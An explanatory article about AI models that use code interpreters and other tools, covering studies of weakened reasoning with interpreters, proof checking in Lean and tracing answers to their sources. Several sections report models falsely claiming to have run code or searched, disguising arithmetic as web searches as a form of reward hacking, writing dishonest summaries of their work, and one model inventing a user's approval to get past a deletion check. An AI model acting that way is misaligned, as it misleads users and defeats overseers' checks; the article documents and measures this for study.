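A benchmark that checks only answers cannot detect when a model gets the right number but justifies it poorly. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) looked for such cases in *From Proof to Program*. They argue that a model with an interpreter tends to narrow its reasoning to what the interpreter can compute, which they call Tool-Induced Myopia. For example, the model may try many cases instead of proving a general claim. The term does not cover using code for an exact calculation within a full derivation.

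The researchers collected competition problems for which Python is useful but not sufficient. GPT-5 sorted the candidates, and 1,679 passed. To check GPT-5's sorting, two of the researchers independently labelled a sample of 40 problems. Both agreed with GPT-5 on about three-quarters of the sampled problems it had put in this category. The team then gave 1,000 of the problems to seven models, each with and without its maker's interpreter.

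The evaluation first compared final answers. For problems answered correctly, GPT-5 then read a model's two solutions in random order and scored each from 0 to 5 for faulty logic, unsupported assumptions, unsuitable strategy and errors in algebra or arithmetic. The solution with the lower average won, and in a tie GPT-5 chose the clearer one.

| | Correct without interpreter | Correct with interpreter | Solution without interpreter preferred |
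|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% | 28.7% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% | 27.0% | 54.4% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% | 64.4% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% | 71.9% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% | 25.1% | 52.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% | 45.7% | 54.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% |
| Average | 37.8% | 43.3% | 52.4% |

The abstract reports two of these results together, but they come from different models. The largest accuracy gain, 19.3 percentage points, was for o4-mini, whose solutions with the interpreter also won slightly more often than those without. Judges preferred reasoning without tools by as much as 41.5%, but that was for GPT-4.1-mini, whose accuracy fell when it had the tool. The 41.5% is the relative difference between win rates of 58.6% and 41.4%, which are 17.2 percentage points apart.

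The two models that gained most from the interpreter, o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, are also the only two whose solutions won more often with it than without it. Opus 4's solutions with the interpreter won by as large a margin as GPT-4.1-mini's did without it. These preferences do not support the abstract's claim that reasoning "consistently deteriorates", and an average of 52.4% is close to an even split. Megagon Labs, where the three researchers work, goes further and says that access to an interpreter can hurt models' reasoning ability. But the experiment compared written solutions, and a model may well be able to give a proof that it left out.

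### How GPT-5 judged the reasoning

GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the seven models. Both solutions in each pair came from the same model, so a bias toward its own style would not explain the results, but a bias against computational evidence could. The judging criteria come from a study of proofs for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, where solutions lose marks for unproved steps even if the conclusion is true. A judge applying that standard will count a computer search as an unjustified step, whether or not the answer is correct. This may also partly explain the finding that errors of logic, assumption and strategy became more common with the interpreter, while errors in algebra and arithmetic became rarer.

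OpenAI does not release the full reasoning of o4-mini and GPT-5, so the judge had only the solution that each model wrote out. A step missing from that solution may have been present in the hidden reasoning.

Two other measures point more consistently towards weaker arguments. One is the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks. With the interpreter, this share rose for all seven models, from 46.2% to 48.8% on average. But correct solutions written without the tool already lacked nearly half of the steps, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that a valid argument scores badly if it differs from the reference solution.

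The other measure comes from a process reward model, a network trained on about 800,000 labelled steps to rate each step of a solution. Its average rating fell from 76.7% to 71.1%, with declines for six of the seven models. The same network rated GPT-4.1-mini's solutions at 93.0% and GPT-5's at 57.5%, although GPT-5 solved more than twice as many problems. According to the paper, such networks work poorly on the long, self-correcting solutions of stronger models. If length lowers the rating, the extra text around programs and their outputs could lower it too.

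The gap on these measures generally widened as a model ran more code. That fits the researchers' explanation, but the models chose how often to run code. A problem that takes twelve runs is probably harder than one that takes two, or better suited to trial and error, and either difference could affect the written argument. Models could also skip the tool entirely, and GPT-5 used it on only 73.7% of the problems, so about a quarter of its solutions "with the interpreter" involved no code runs.

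Two of the researchers read some solutions themselves. For each model they took the ten most suspicious correct ones, in which GPT-5 had preferred the version without tools, the network had flagged an error, and the most reference steps were missing. They found myopia in only 54.3% of these 70 solutions, even though they had picked the ones most likely to show it. This confirms that the behaviour exists, but a sample selected this way is weak evidence of how common it is.

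One of their examples, by Gemini 2.5 Flash, shows both the weakness and what the tool contributed. The problem asks for every set of six consecutive positive whole numbers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Working by hand, Gemini assumed that the third pair was the two largest numbers and found one set, 6 to 11, where 6 × 9 + 7 × 8 = 10 × 11. It then ran a program that tried all 15 ways of forming the pairs for sets up to some limit, and found two more, 1 to 6 and 2 to 7. It concluded that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

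The answer is right, but a search up to a limit can't rule out a solution beyond it. The missing argument takes only a few lines. Call the smallest number n. The third product is at most (n + 4)(n + 5). The other two add up to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2), which pairs the four smallest numbers in the way that gives the lowest total. A solution therefore needs

2n² + 6n + 2 ≤ n² + 9n + 20

which simplifies to (n − 6)(n + 3) ≤ 0, so n can be at most 6. With this bound, a program that checks n from 1 to 6 completes a proof. Without it, the same program provides evidence. But if Gemini had relied only on its own derivation, it would have missed two of the three sets. The interpreter gave it the right answer and no reason to look for the bound.

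How much a missing general argument matters depends on what the user needs. It doesn't matter in a competition that marks only answers. But an engineer who wants to know whether a design is safe at every load needs that argument, because even a thousand successful simulations cover only the loads tested.

The researchers tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. The first added a sentence to each problem telling the model to treat code and its results as hints and derive the solution mathematically. The resulting solutions beat the model's ordinary ones with the tool in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. The second remedy was direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the better one in each pair more likely. The researchers used the same added sentence to produce the better solutions, then made the worse ones by having GPT-4.1 rewrite parts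 of them to rely on code, with the same results. The trained model's solutions won 58.2% of comparisons. Its accuracy was 27.6%, only six more correct answers in 1,000 than with the ordinary tool, which could easily be chance. Since GPT-5 again judged the comparisons, the clearest result is that training can change how a model presents its use of code without lowering its accuracy.

### When the tool checks the proof

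A Python interpreter doesn't check whether an argument is logically valid, but some other programs do. Lean is a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that software can verify them. The model writes a statement and a series of commands that build a proof of it. A small core program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and the accepted axioms. The same text always gets the same result if the library of definitions and earlier theorems is unchanged. Lean is therefore an execution tool like the Python interpreter, and a model can use it in the same cycle of writing, running and reading.

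The proof checker Lean verifies much more, however. In the problem of the six consecutive numbers, Lean would not accept the search as a proof that there are no other solutions. The model would have to prove that n is at most 6, and Lean could then check the six remaining cases by calculation. The gap that GPT-5 had to judge in prose would produce an error message, so this kind of error would not pass silently.

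Proof checkers can now handle very long arguments written by models. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, draws on several large areas of modern mathematics. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), the new models formalised the proof in 30 hours. Formalising a proof means writing out every step, including those that mathematicians leave to the reader, in a form that software can check.

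Nobody has to read all of that to trust the result. In Lean, the theorem itself fits on one line:

```lean
∀ n a b c : ℕ, n > 2 → a > 0 → b > 0 → c > 0 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

The first symbol means "for all", ℕ stands for the whole numbers from 0 upwards, and the arrows mean "implies". A reader who knows this can compare the line with the theorem in English. The reader also needs to check that the proof adds no axioms of its own and contains no `sorry`, which Lean accepts, with a warning, in place of a missing proof. Lean can list the axioms that a theorem depends on.

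Few questions are as easy to compare with their formal versions. The savings example, copied into Lean with its library of mathematics, can go wrong immediately:

```lean
theorem balance : 2500 * (1 + 4/100/12)^120 = 2500 := by norm_num
```

The part before `:=` is the statement, and `norm_num` is a command that proves it by calculation. Lean accepts the proof, although under the statement the saver seems to earn no interest. Lean treats these numbers as whole numbers unless the author specifies another kind, and whole-number division drops the remainder. So 4/100 is 0, the term in brackets is 1, and the balance stays at 2,500 dollars. The proof is valid, but the theorem is about a different calculation from the one the saver had in mind.

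Choosing the right kind of number does not prevent the mistake that opened this section. With fractions, Lean will accept a proof that 2,500 × 1.04¹⁰ lies between 3,700.61 and 3,700.62. That result is correct for yearly compounding, but the saver's account compounds monthly. Lean also cannot check whether the bank pays 4%.

Problems that call for an answer instead of a proof have a further loophole. If a model is asked to find every n that solves the six-number problem, it could state in Lean that the solutions are all the n that solve it. The kernel would accept this because it is true by definition. Whoever sets the task has to require an explicit list, such as 1, 2 and 6.

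The checker therefore does not verify that the formal statement matches the question. Someone who understands both the question and the library's definitions has to compare the two, which is much less work than checking a proof of hundreds of pages. Another model can help by translating the statement back into English, but that translation also depends on a model's weights.

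## False reports of running code or searching

A model often includes a sentence about how it got its answer, such as "I calculated this in Python" or "I checked the bank's website". The model writes this sentence itself, and the software that runs the tools doesn't check it, so the sentence can be false even when the answer is right.

In the savings example, "I calculated this in Python" is true because the trajectory contains a program and its output. A model that guessed the balance could write the same sentence, and a user who sees only the final answer could not tell whether it was true.

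### Code on an imaginary laptop

In April 2025, the non-profit research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, in which Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues describe tests of OpenAI's o3. The model had no code tool. Human testers and automated agents held over a thousand conversations with it, and 71 of the transcripts include a claim by o3 that it had run code on its own laptop.

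In one conversation, a user asked o3 for a random prime number. The model gave a number and, when questioned, said it had tested the number with a program. But the number was divisible by 3, which any real test would have caught. When the user pointed this out, o3 said it had made a copying error and could not recover the original prime because it had already closed the interpreter.

The false claim was discovered only because the number was easy to check. If o3 had given a real prime, its story about the program would still have been false, but the user would have had no reason to doubt it.

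The 71 transcripts don't show how often false claims occur in everyday use. Some of the conversations were attempts to draw out such claims, and the o3 that OpenAI released in ChatGPT could actually run Python.

### Possible causes

Transluce offers several hypotheses for these false reports, some of which would apply to any language model. A model may hallucinate having run code, or go along with a user who assumes that it can. It may also have been trained with a code tool and keep describing its use after a developer has removed the tool.

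Other explanations apply to models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. If training rewards only correct final answers, a model gets no reward for admitting that it can't do a calculation, but a guess is sometimes rewarded. Pretending to run a program might even help on some training problems, because the model then writes out intermediate results.

The last explanation is missing context. OpenAI's reasoning models did not keep their reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, so when a user asked o3 how it had found a number, it could no longer read the reasoning it had used. It had to give some account, and "I ran a program" is a plausible one.

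If the missing tool is the main cause, false claims should largely stop once a developer connects an interpreter. If the discarded reasoning is the cause, the false claims should appear mostly in answers to follow-up questions and become rarer when the model can still read its earlier reasoning.

Halstead and Westover document a related failure in o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. They gave it code, asked for the result, and told it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written. They note that when an ordinary model falsely claims to have done such a task, the cause could be hallucination, a wish to please the user or deliberate deception. With a reasoning model, they could read the chain of thought, and they report frequently finding intentional deception there when requests of this kind were difficult. They suggest that deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training models to reason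 about written rules before answering, might cause the behaviour, but they also list rival hypotheses and experiments that could distinguish between them.

### Calculator hacking

A model can also use a tool but misreport what it used it for. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, sometimes did arithmetic with its web browser tool while presenting this as a search. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this "calculator hacking" and classifies it as reward hacking.

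An earlier OpenAI post on production evaluations, from December 2025, traces this behavior to a bug in training that rewarded superficial use of the web. The model was rewarded for opening the browser even when it needed nothing from it, and a sum is an easy query to send. Feng and colleagues had avoided a similar problem with ReTool by giving no extra reward for code that ran.

The arithmetic may be correct, but the claim about what kind of source the answer came from is false. A calculation uses only what the model puts into it, while a search can bring in outside facts.

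In the example of the saver who named a bank but no interest rate, suppose the model remembers a rate of 4%, enters the compound-interest formula into its browser tool, gets 3,727.08 and tells the saver that it looked this up. The saver will reasonably conclude that the bank currently pays 4%, but nobody has checked the rate. If the bank has cut it to 3%, the model's claim to have searched removes the saver's best reason to check. Even if the bank still pays 4%, the model has claimed evidence that it doesn't have.

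With an honest description, such as "I used a rate of 4% from memory and calculated the balance", the saver would get the same number and know which part to verify.

### Rates in ChatGPT conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often such false reports occur in real use. They took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, removed identifying information, and had GPT-5 Thinking grade the model's last reply in each, with access to the model's reasoning. They used about 200,000 conversations with GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and January 2026, and about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March 2026.

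They also tried to forecast GPT-5.4's rates from conversations with the previous model. They cut each conversation off after a user's message, had GPT-5.4 write a new reply, and graded that reply. The table gives cases per 100,000 replies for five of their 20 categories.

| | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
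| Claiming to have completed a task without doing so | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Claiming physical experiences, possessions or contacts | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |

GPT-5.4 misstated or invented tool results in about one reply in 480, and disguised its use of the browser as a calculator in about one in 2,800. Both rates were roughly three times GPT-5.2's. Claims of the last kind in the table, which would include o3's claim about a laptop, became less common.

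OpenAI reports that GPT-5.1's calculator hacking had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in these comparisons. That would put it above 322 cases per 100,000, the rate at which GPT-5.4 presented something as true although its own reasoning indicated otherwise. The rate of calculator hacking therefore fell sharply after GPT-5.1 and then rose part of the way back.

The rates may have risen from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 because the newer model used tools more often, even if it described each tool call just as honestly. They are shares of all replies, including those that involved no tool, so they depend on how often a model uses tools. For a typical category, rates also varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models.

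The sample also leaves out much of the work that people do with interpreters. Williams and colleagues excluded conversations with file attachments, such as those in which a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks for totals. They also excluded conversations from business accounts, developers' own applications and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

The forecast for misreported tool results was within 5% of the actual rate, but calculator hacking was 21 times as common as forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between their simulation and the real ChatGPT, which they suspect came from the software that generated the replies. If they are right, the same model can report its searches accurately in one setup and falsely in another, so a developer who connects the model to a different search tool can't assume OpenAI's rates will apply.

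In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1 hacked the calculator about as often on these old prompts as it had in actual use, so the behavior evidently came from the model rather than from anything new in what users were asking.

### Missing tools and false summaries

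One of Anthropic's tests, like Transluce's, uses prompts that call for a tool the model doesn't have. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview avoided inventing anything on 84.8% of these prompts, compared with 35.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 26.0% for Opus 4.6.

*Honesty & Hallucinations* also reports that when earlier models failed, they often wrote both the tool call and a block containing its result, as if a shell or database had run. If no software stops a model after the call, the model can go on to write the output itself. Mythos Preview instead said that it lacked the tool and offered an alternative.

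Even when the tools work, a model can give a false summary of what it did with them. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports how often models gave false reports about any part of their work, including tool use, during reinforcement learning. An automated classifier compared the model's final report with its actions in the same episode. On a shared set of training environments, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6, 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6, between 0.16% and 0.30% for more recent models, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are best read as lower limits because the classifier flagged only clear contradictions.

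Another test found much higher rates. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's reading of an earlier Anthropic system card, reports that Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work 65.2% of the time and Fable 5 did 4.6% of the time. The rate for Sonnet 4.6 is about 140 times the one from the training episodes, so the two tests must count very different things. Either test can be used to compare models, but neither gives the chance that a particular summary is false.

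A summary can also mislead by leaving out where an answer came from. Anthropic tested whether models that find leaked answers in a coding environment use them without telling the user. Mythos 5.1 did this much less often than Opus 5, though about as often as earlier models. As with calculator hacking, the answer may be correct, but the user will think the model worked it out.

### Whether the problem has shrunk

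On Anthropic's tests, the rate of false reports in the shared training environments fell by about two-thirds from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1, and the improvement when tools were missing was larger. Most of the decline in the training environments came before Mythos 5.1, however, since some other recent models did equally well.

In OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, by contrast, misreported tool results became more common between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI also used 120,000 of its employees' coding sessions to simulate the next model, GPT-5.5, and found it more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories. The two companies' results are compatible because they tested different models on different tasks. Together, the results show that greater capability alone does not eliminate false reports.

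Later improvements may be harder to measure. OpenAI's graders read the model's reasoning, and some grading categories, such as presenting information that the model has indicated is untrue, depend on what the reasoning contains. OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a falling rate could mean that the model's reasoning reveals less rather than that its behaviour has improved. OpenAI has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all uses of Astra that involve tools, inside and outside the company.

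### Comparing the claim with the log

The most direct way to check whether a model ran code or searched is to compare its claim with a log of its tool calls, which doesn't require access to its reasoning. The software around a model can record each call and its output, and this log also helps trace an answer to its sources. If a model says it ran a program to get a number, the log should contain the program and an output with that number. If it says it looked up a bank's rate, the log should contain a search for that rate and a result that includes it. A browser call containing only a formula doesn't support the claim that the model looked up the rate.

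Sheahan and Carroll's results suggest that such a record is often enough to measure misbehaviour. They hid the reasoning from their grader but left the tool calls and final replies. Across their categories of misalignment, the average error in predicting real-world rates rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Their predictions got much worse for concealed uncertainty, which is harder to detect without seeing the reasoning.

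The software produces the tool outputs in a log, but the model writes the calls, and a call can contain a false statement. In one case that Anthropic found in its own internal use, a deletion required the user's explicit approval. Fable 5.1 got past the check by quoting the user as saying "Bypass limit for deletes please", which the user had never written. The log of calls would contain an approval, and only a comparison with the user's actual messages would reveal that it was made up. A call may also have failed or timed out, so its presence in the log does not prove that it returned a result.

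Developers can usually get these records. Chat app users often see much less, perhaps a brief note that the model searched or analysed something, and sometimes only the answer. They can ask for the program and run it themselves, which tests the calculation but not the claim that the model ran it. For a search, they can ask for the page and check that it contains the fact. Asking the model whether it used the tool produces another unverified account. o3 answered that question with a story about a closed interpreter.

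## Tracing an answer to its sources

A log can show that a program ran and what it printed, but not where the numbers in the program came from. Computer scientists call the record of the sources and operations behind a value its provenance, and the way to check a value depends on that record. Anyone who has the program can check a computed value by rerunning the program. A reader can check a fact from a file or web page by opening the source. A fact that the model remembered can't be traced to a single document, because it came from training on a vast number of texts, and researchers can only estimate which of them influenced it.

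### The savings program, line by line

Suppose a saver uploads a file with the balance of an account, names the bank, and asks what the account will hold in 10 years with monthly compounding, and how much of that will be interest. The question contains no interest rate, so the model uses the 4% that it remembers:

```python
years = 10
start = float(open("balance.txt").read())
rate = 0.04
months = 12 * years
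growth = (1 + rate/12) ** months
balance = start * growth
interest = balance - start
print(f"{balance:,.2f} {interest:,.2f}")
```

The file contains 2500, and the program prints 3,727.08 and 1,227.08.

| Name | Value | Label | Sources behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| years | 10 | Given | Question |
| start | 2,500 | Read from a file | File |
| rate | 0.04 | Remembered | Weights |
| months | 120 | Computed | Question |
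| growth | 1.4908 | Computed | Question, weights |
| balance | 3,727.08 | Computed | Question, file, weights |
| interest | 1,227.08 | Computed | Question, file, weights |

(The model also remembered that a year has 12 months, but the table leaves this out because nobody needs to check it.)

The last column follows one rule. If a function f computes a value from x₁ to xₙ, and S(x) is the set of sources behind x, then

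S(f(x₁, ..., xₙ)) = S(x₁) ∪ ... ∪ S(xₙ)

where ∪ joins the sets. The remembered rate therefore reaches the growth factor, the balance and the interest, and so both of the numbers that the saver reads. It does not reach the number of months.

If the bank now pays 3%, the model's balance is about 10% too high and its interest 40% too high, though both errors come from the same line. The labels show which values depend on the rate, but not how strongly. Measuring that requires changing the rate and running the program again.

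The rule can be too cautious. It would trace `0 * rate` to the weights, although the result is zero whatever the rate is. It also misses some dependence unless the software treats conditions separately. If the program contains `if rate > 0.035: advice = "stay"`, the word "stay" isn't computed from any earlier value, but the rate determines whether the saver reads it. Security researchers call this an implicit flow, and handle it by adding the condition's sources to those of any value the program sets under that condition.

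A more serious gap is that the labels cover the values but not the formula. If the model had compounded yearly, the table's labels for the growth factor, the balance and the interest would not have changed.

Someone also has to label the typed numbers by source. The call to `open` shows that the balance came from a file, but 10 and 0.04 look alike in the code. Software that searched the question for both numbers would find 10 but not 0.04. The saver didn't give that rate, but the search would also have missed it if the saver had written "4%". A search that also looked for 4 could make the opposite mistake by matching a mention of 4 accounts.

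### Recording provenance automatically

Once the inputs have labels, software can apply the rule by itself. Because a Python program can redefine multiplication, a number can carry its sources with it:

```python
class Traced:
    def __init__(self, value, sources):
        self.value = value
        self.sources = sources
    def __mul__(self, other):
        return Traced(self.value * other.value,
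                      self.sources | other.sources)
```

The vertical bar joins two sets. Multiplying `Traced(2500, {"file"})` by `Traced(1.49, {"weights"})` gives 3,725 with both labels attached. A usable version would need the other operations too, and it would lose the labels whenever the program passed a bare number to a library that doesn't track them.

Most systems record less detail than this and treat a whole run as one step. They often use PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013. PROV has three basic classes: entities, which are data; activities, which use data and generate more of it; and agents, the people or programs responsible. In its terms, the savings example looks like this:

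```
first model call    used             question
program             wasGeneratedBy   first model call
run                 used             program, balance.txt
output              wasGeneratedBy   run
second model call   used             question, program, output
answer              wasGeneratedBy   second model call
```

Reading from the bottom up leads from the answer to the file and the question.

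*PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended the standard to AI agents. It added classes for agents, tool runs and model calls, and it represents each model call as using a prompt and generating a response. Developers add one line above a tool's code, and the software automatically records the inputs and outputs of every run. A wrapper around the language model records prompts and responses, along with the model's name, provider and settings.

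The test case was a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. A physics simulation scores possible settings for the next layer, and GPT-4o chooses among them. Each choice influences the next, so one bad decision can affect thousands of later layers. The researchers want to be able to trace a problem to the layer where it began. The evaluation was preliminary because the live link between the printer's sensors and the simulation was still under development. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025), which describes a related design, also stores each tool call as a PROV activity, recording the arguments as data the activity used and the results as data it generated.

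Such a record lets a reader trace the remembered 4% rate back only to the first model call. The record identifies the model but not the texts the model learned the rate from.

In addition, "used" means only that the output was in the model's context, and models can ignore what is there, as DeepEyes did with its image crops. Even an output that influenced the answer may not support it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on the provenance of agents' output, therefore separates two views of a run. The first contains everything that happened and what led to what, while the second contains only the links between a claim and the evidence for or against it. The outdated 4% belongs in the first view because it caused the answer, but it is not evidence of what the bank pays.

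None of the benchmarks in that survey tests the whole chain from sources to final claim, and few of the systems protect their records against later changes. The survey started from 15 chosen works and followed citations, so it may have missed benchmarks or systems that do.

### When a model rewrites a value

Labels work well inside a program, where every operation has a fixed rule, but not when a value passes through a language model. If Python prints 3,727.08 and the model tells the saver "a little over 3,700 dollars", no operation connects the two. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) describes this problem for security software, which has long followed untrusted data through a computer's memory. Agents paraphrase, summarise and translate what they read, so the data reappears in words the software has never stored. The paper's tool, NeuroTaint, reads the full log after the run and reconstructs the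 likely connections.

Another approach is to have the model label its own inputs. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) adds instructions to the system prompt and extra fields to every tool, so that the model has to state the source of each argument when it makes a call. This is easy to add to an existing agent, but the model writes the labels itself, so they can be false, just as its claims to have run code can be.

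*GenerationPrograms* (2025) requires the model to write its answer as a list of function calls, such as `paraphrase(S1)`, instead of prose. The arguments must be numbered source sentences or other calls, so a reader can trace each part of the finished answer to particular sentences. A paraphrase can still distort its source, but the reader can compare the two. *LMLineage* (2026) aims for the same sentence-by-sentence links without changing how the agent works, using software that runs beside it on ordinary processors.

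A web page can change after a model cites it, so opening the page later may not show whether the model read it correctly. Suppose the model had looked up the rate and cited the bank's page, which now shows 3%, not the rate the model used. Either the model misread the page or the bank has since changed it. Only a copy of the page from the time of the search can show which happened, and neither the copy nor the live page can rule out that the bank published a wrong figure.

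### Influence functions

One way to test whether a remembered fact depends on a particular text is to remove that text from the training data, retrain the model, and see whether its answer changes. Training a large model is too expensive to repeat for every text, but influence functions estimate the result without retraining.

Let L(x, θ) be the loss on a text x when the weights are θ, which is high if the model predicts the text badly. Training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss over N texts. Now give one text x a little extra importance, ε:

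θ(ε) = the weights that minimise (1/N) Σ L(xᵢ, θ) + ε L(x, θ)

Setting ε to −1/N removes the text altogether. The method calculates how the best weights start to move as ε moves away from zero, and what that does to some quantity f, such as the log-probability of a particular answer:

I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

The last factor, ∇L, is the direction in which the loss on the text rises fastest, and ∇f is the direction in which f rises fastest. H, the Hessian, measures how sharply the average loss curves, and so how strongly the rest of the data constrains the weights. A positive I(x) means the text made the answer more likely.

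A model with a single weight, θ, shows how accurate the estimate is. Suppose the model's only task is to state the bank's rate, and its four training texts give the rate as 4, 4, 4 and 3%. If the loss is half the squared error, training sets θ to the average, 3.75, and H is 1. The influence of the last text on θ is then −(3.75 − 3) = −0.75. The estimated change in θ from removing that text is −0.75 × (−1/4), or about +0.19, which would raise θ to 3.94. Retraining without the text gives 4. With 4,000 texts in the same proportions, the estimated and true effects of removing one text would differ by 0.025%.

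For a model with 7 billion weights, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Scoring every training text for a single question also takes about as much computation as the original training.

### Texts that contain facts and texts that show procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models from Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They scored 5 million pieces of training text, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, for 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions per model. A typical factual question was about the height of the tallest mountain. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, or a linear equation, and the models worked them out in prose.

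For each question, the researchers searched the 500 most influential texts for the answer. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the reasoning questions, they found it twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. Yet for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the sample did contain the result of a step, such as 7 − 4 = 3, in texts ranked below the top 500.

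For reasoning questions, the influential texts showed how to solve that kind of problem. Texts that gave the method for finding a slope, in code or mathematical notation, were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger. One was a JavaScript function that computes the equation of a line. A text that influenced the answer to one slope question tended to influence the answers to the others, whatever numbers the questions used, while answers to most factual questions depended on separate sets of texts. Code was more common among the influential texts than in the training data as a whole, but this was true both of texts that made the models' answers more likely and of texts that made them less likely.

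Ruis and colleagues scored only a sample of the training data. If the models had learned their arithmetic from a few rare texts, the sample could easily have missed them. The researchers think this unlikely, partly because the texts they found were clearly relevant. The researchers also did not examine fine-tuning, the later training that makes a model follow instructions. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) looked at that stage in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found a similar connection. The most helpful examples for mathematics were mostly mathematical, but a substantial number of code examples also helped, and mathematics examples helped with code.

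A test from October 2026 gives more reason for caution. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, so they knew which texts had taught it each fact. They then checked what share of those texts each method found. EK-FAC, the approximation that Ruis and colleagues had used, found 70% when one text taught each fact, but 45% when 50 differently worded texts did. Another method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to below 10%. For invented rules, such as which queue to send a stalled vehicle to, no gradient-based method found more than 32%. Keyword search did well throughout, helped by the unusual words in the invented facts.

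Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the loss. If p is the probability the model gives the correct token, the usual gradient contains a factor of 1 − p. So a token the model predicts with 99% confidence counts for a hundredth of what it otherwise would, even if it is the token that states the fact. When they removed this factor and scored each text only by its highest-scoring tokens, the share of texts found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

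A model that can do simple arithmetic is presumably confident that 7 − 4 is 3, so the usual method would give little weight to a text containing that calculation. The absence of such texts from the top 500 may therefore be weaker evidence than it appeared. The similarity between questions of the same type is probably more reliable, because it is based on the scores of all 5 million texts, not just those at the top of each list.

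### Searching the training data for matching text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds passages in an open OLMo model's answer that also appear word for word in the model's training data. It searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of that data in about four and a half seconds.

The search is fast because it uses an index that lists every position in the training data in alphabetical order of the text that begins there. To find the longest match for a piece of the answer, the software finds where that piece would fall in the list and compares it with the entries on either side. It then keeps the matches that are long and consist of uncommon words, and displays up to ten texts for each.

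In one example, OLMo solved a problem from the 2024 AIME contest. The tool found one line of the solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10, in the model's training data. The match is suggestive, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as the cause of an answer or as evidence that the answer is correct. The model might have produced the same line without having seen that text, and a false statement can match a false web page word for word.

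Exact matching works better for quotations than for programs. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens but fell far behind a rival method on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because each new name interrupts the match.

### The formula and the rate

The savings program contains both kinds of knowledge that Ruis and colleagues studied. The line `rate = 0.04` is a fact that may appear in the training data on a page about the bank. The line that calculates the growth factor is a procedure, which the model probably learned from many textbooks, forum posts and programs, each with a small effect. This goes beyond the evidence, since the models in that study reasoned in prose. If it is right, even an accurate tracing method would not find a single source for the formula.

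Neither search would help the saver decide what to do. Attribution can at best explain why the model wrote 4%. It can't show whether the bank still pays that rate, and a page influential in training may be years old. Attribution also requires the training data, which most companies don't release. The saver can check the formula against a textbook and the rate on the bank's website. The label marking the rate as remembered is the part of tracing that helps with these checks.

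### What a repeatable run requires

Rerunning a program checks a computed value only if the second run starts from the same conditions. In the notation o = E(c, s), this requires saving the code c, the part of the state s that the program reads, and enough information about the rules E to reproduce them.

| What to keep | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The code, including earlier code that set any of its variables | Nobody can tell which formula produced the number |
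| The input files | The owner updates the spreadsheet and the total changes |
| The versions of Python and its libraries | A built-in constant or a default setting changes |
| The random seed | A simulation draws different numbers |
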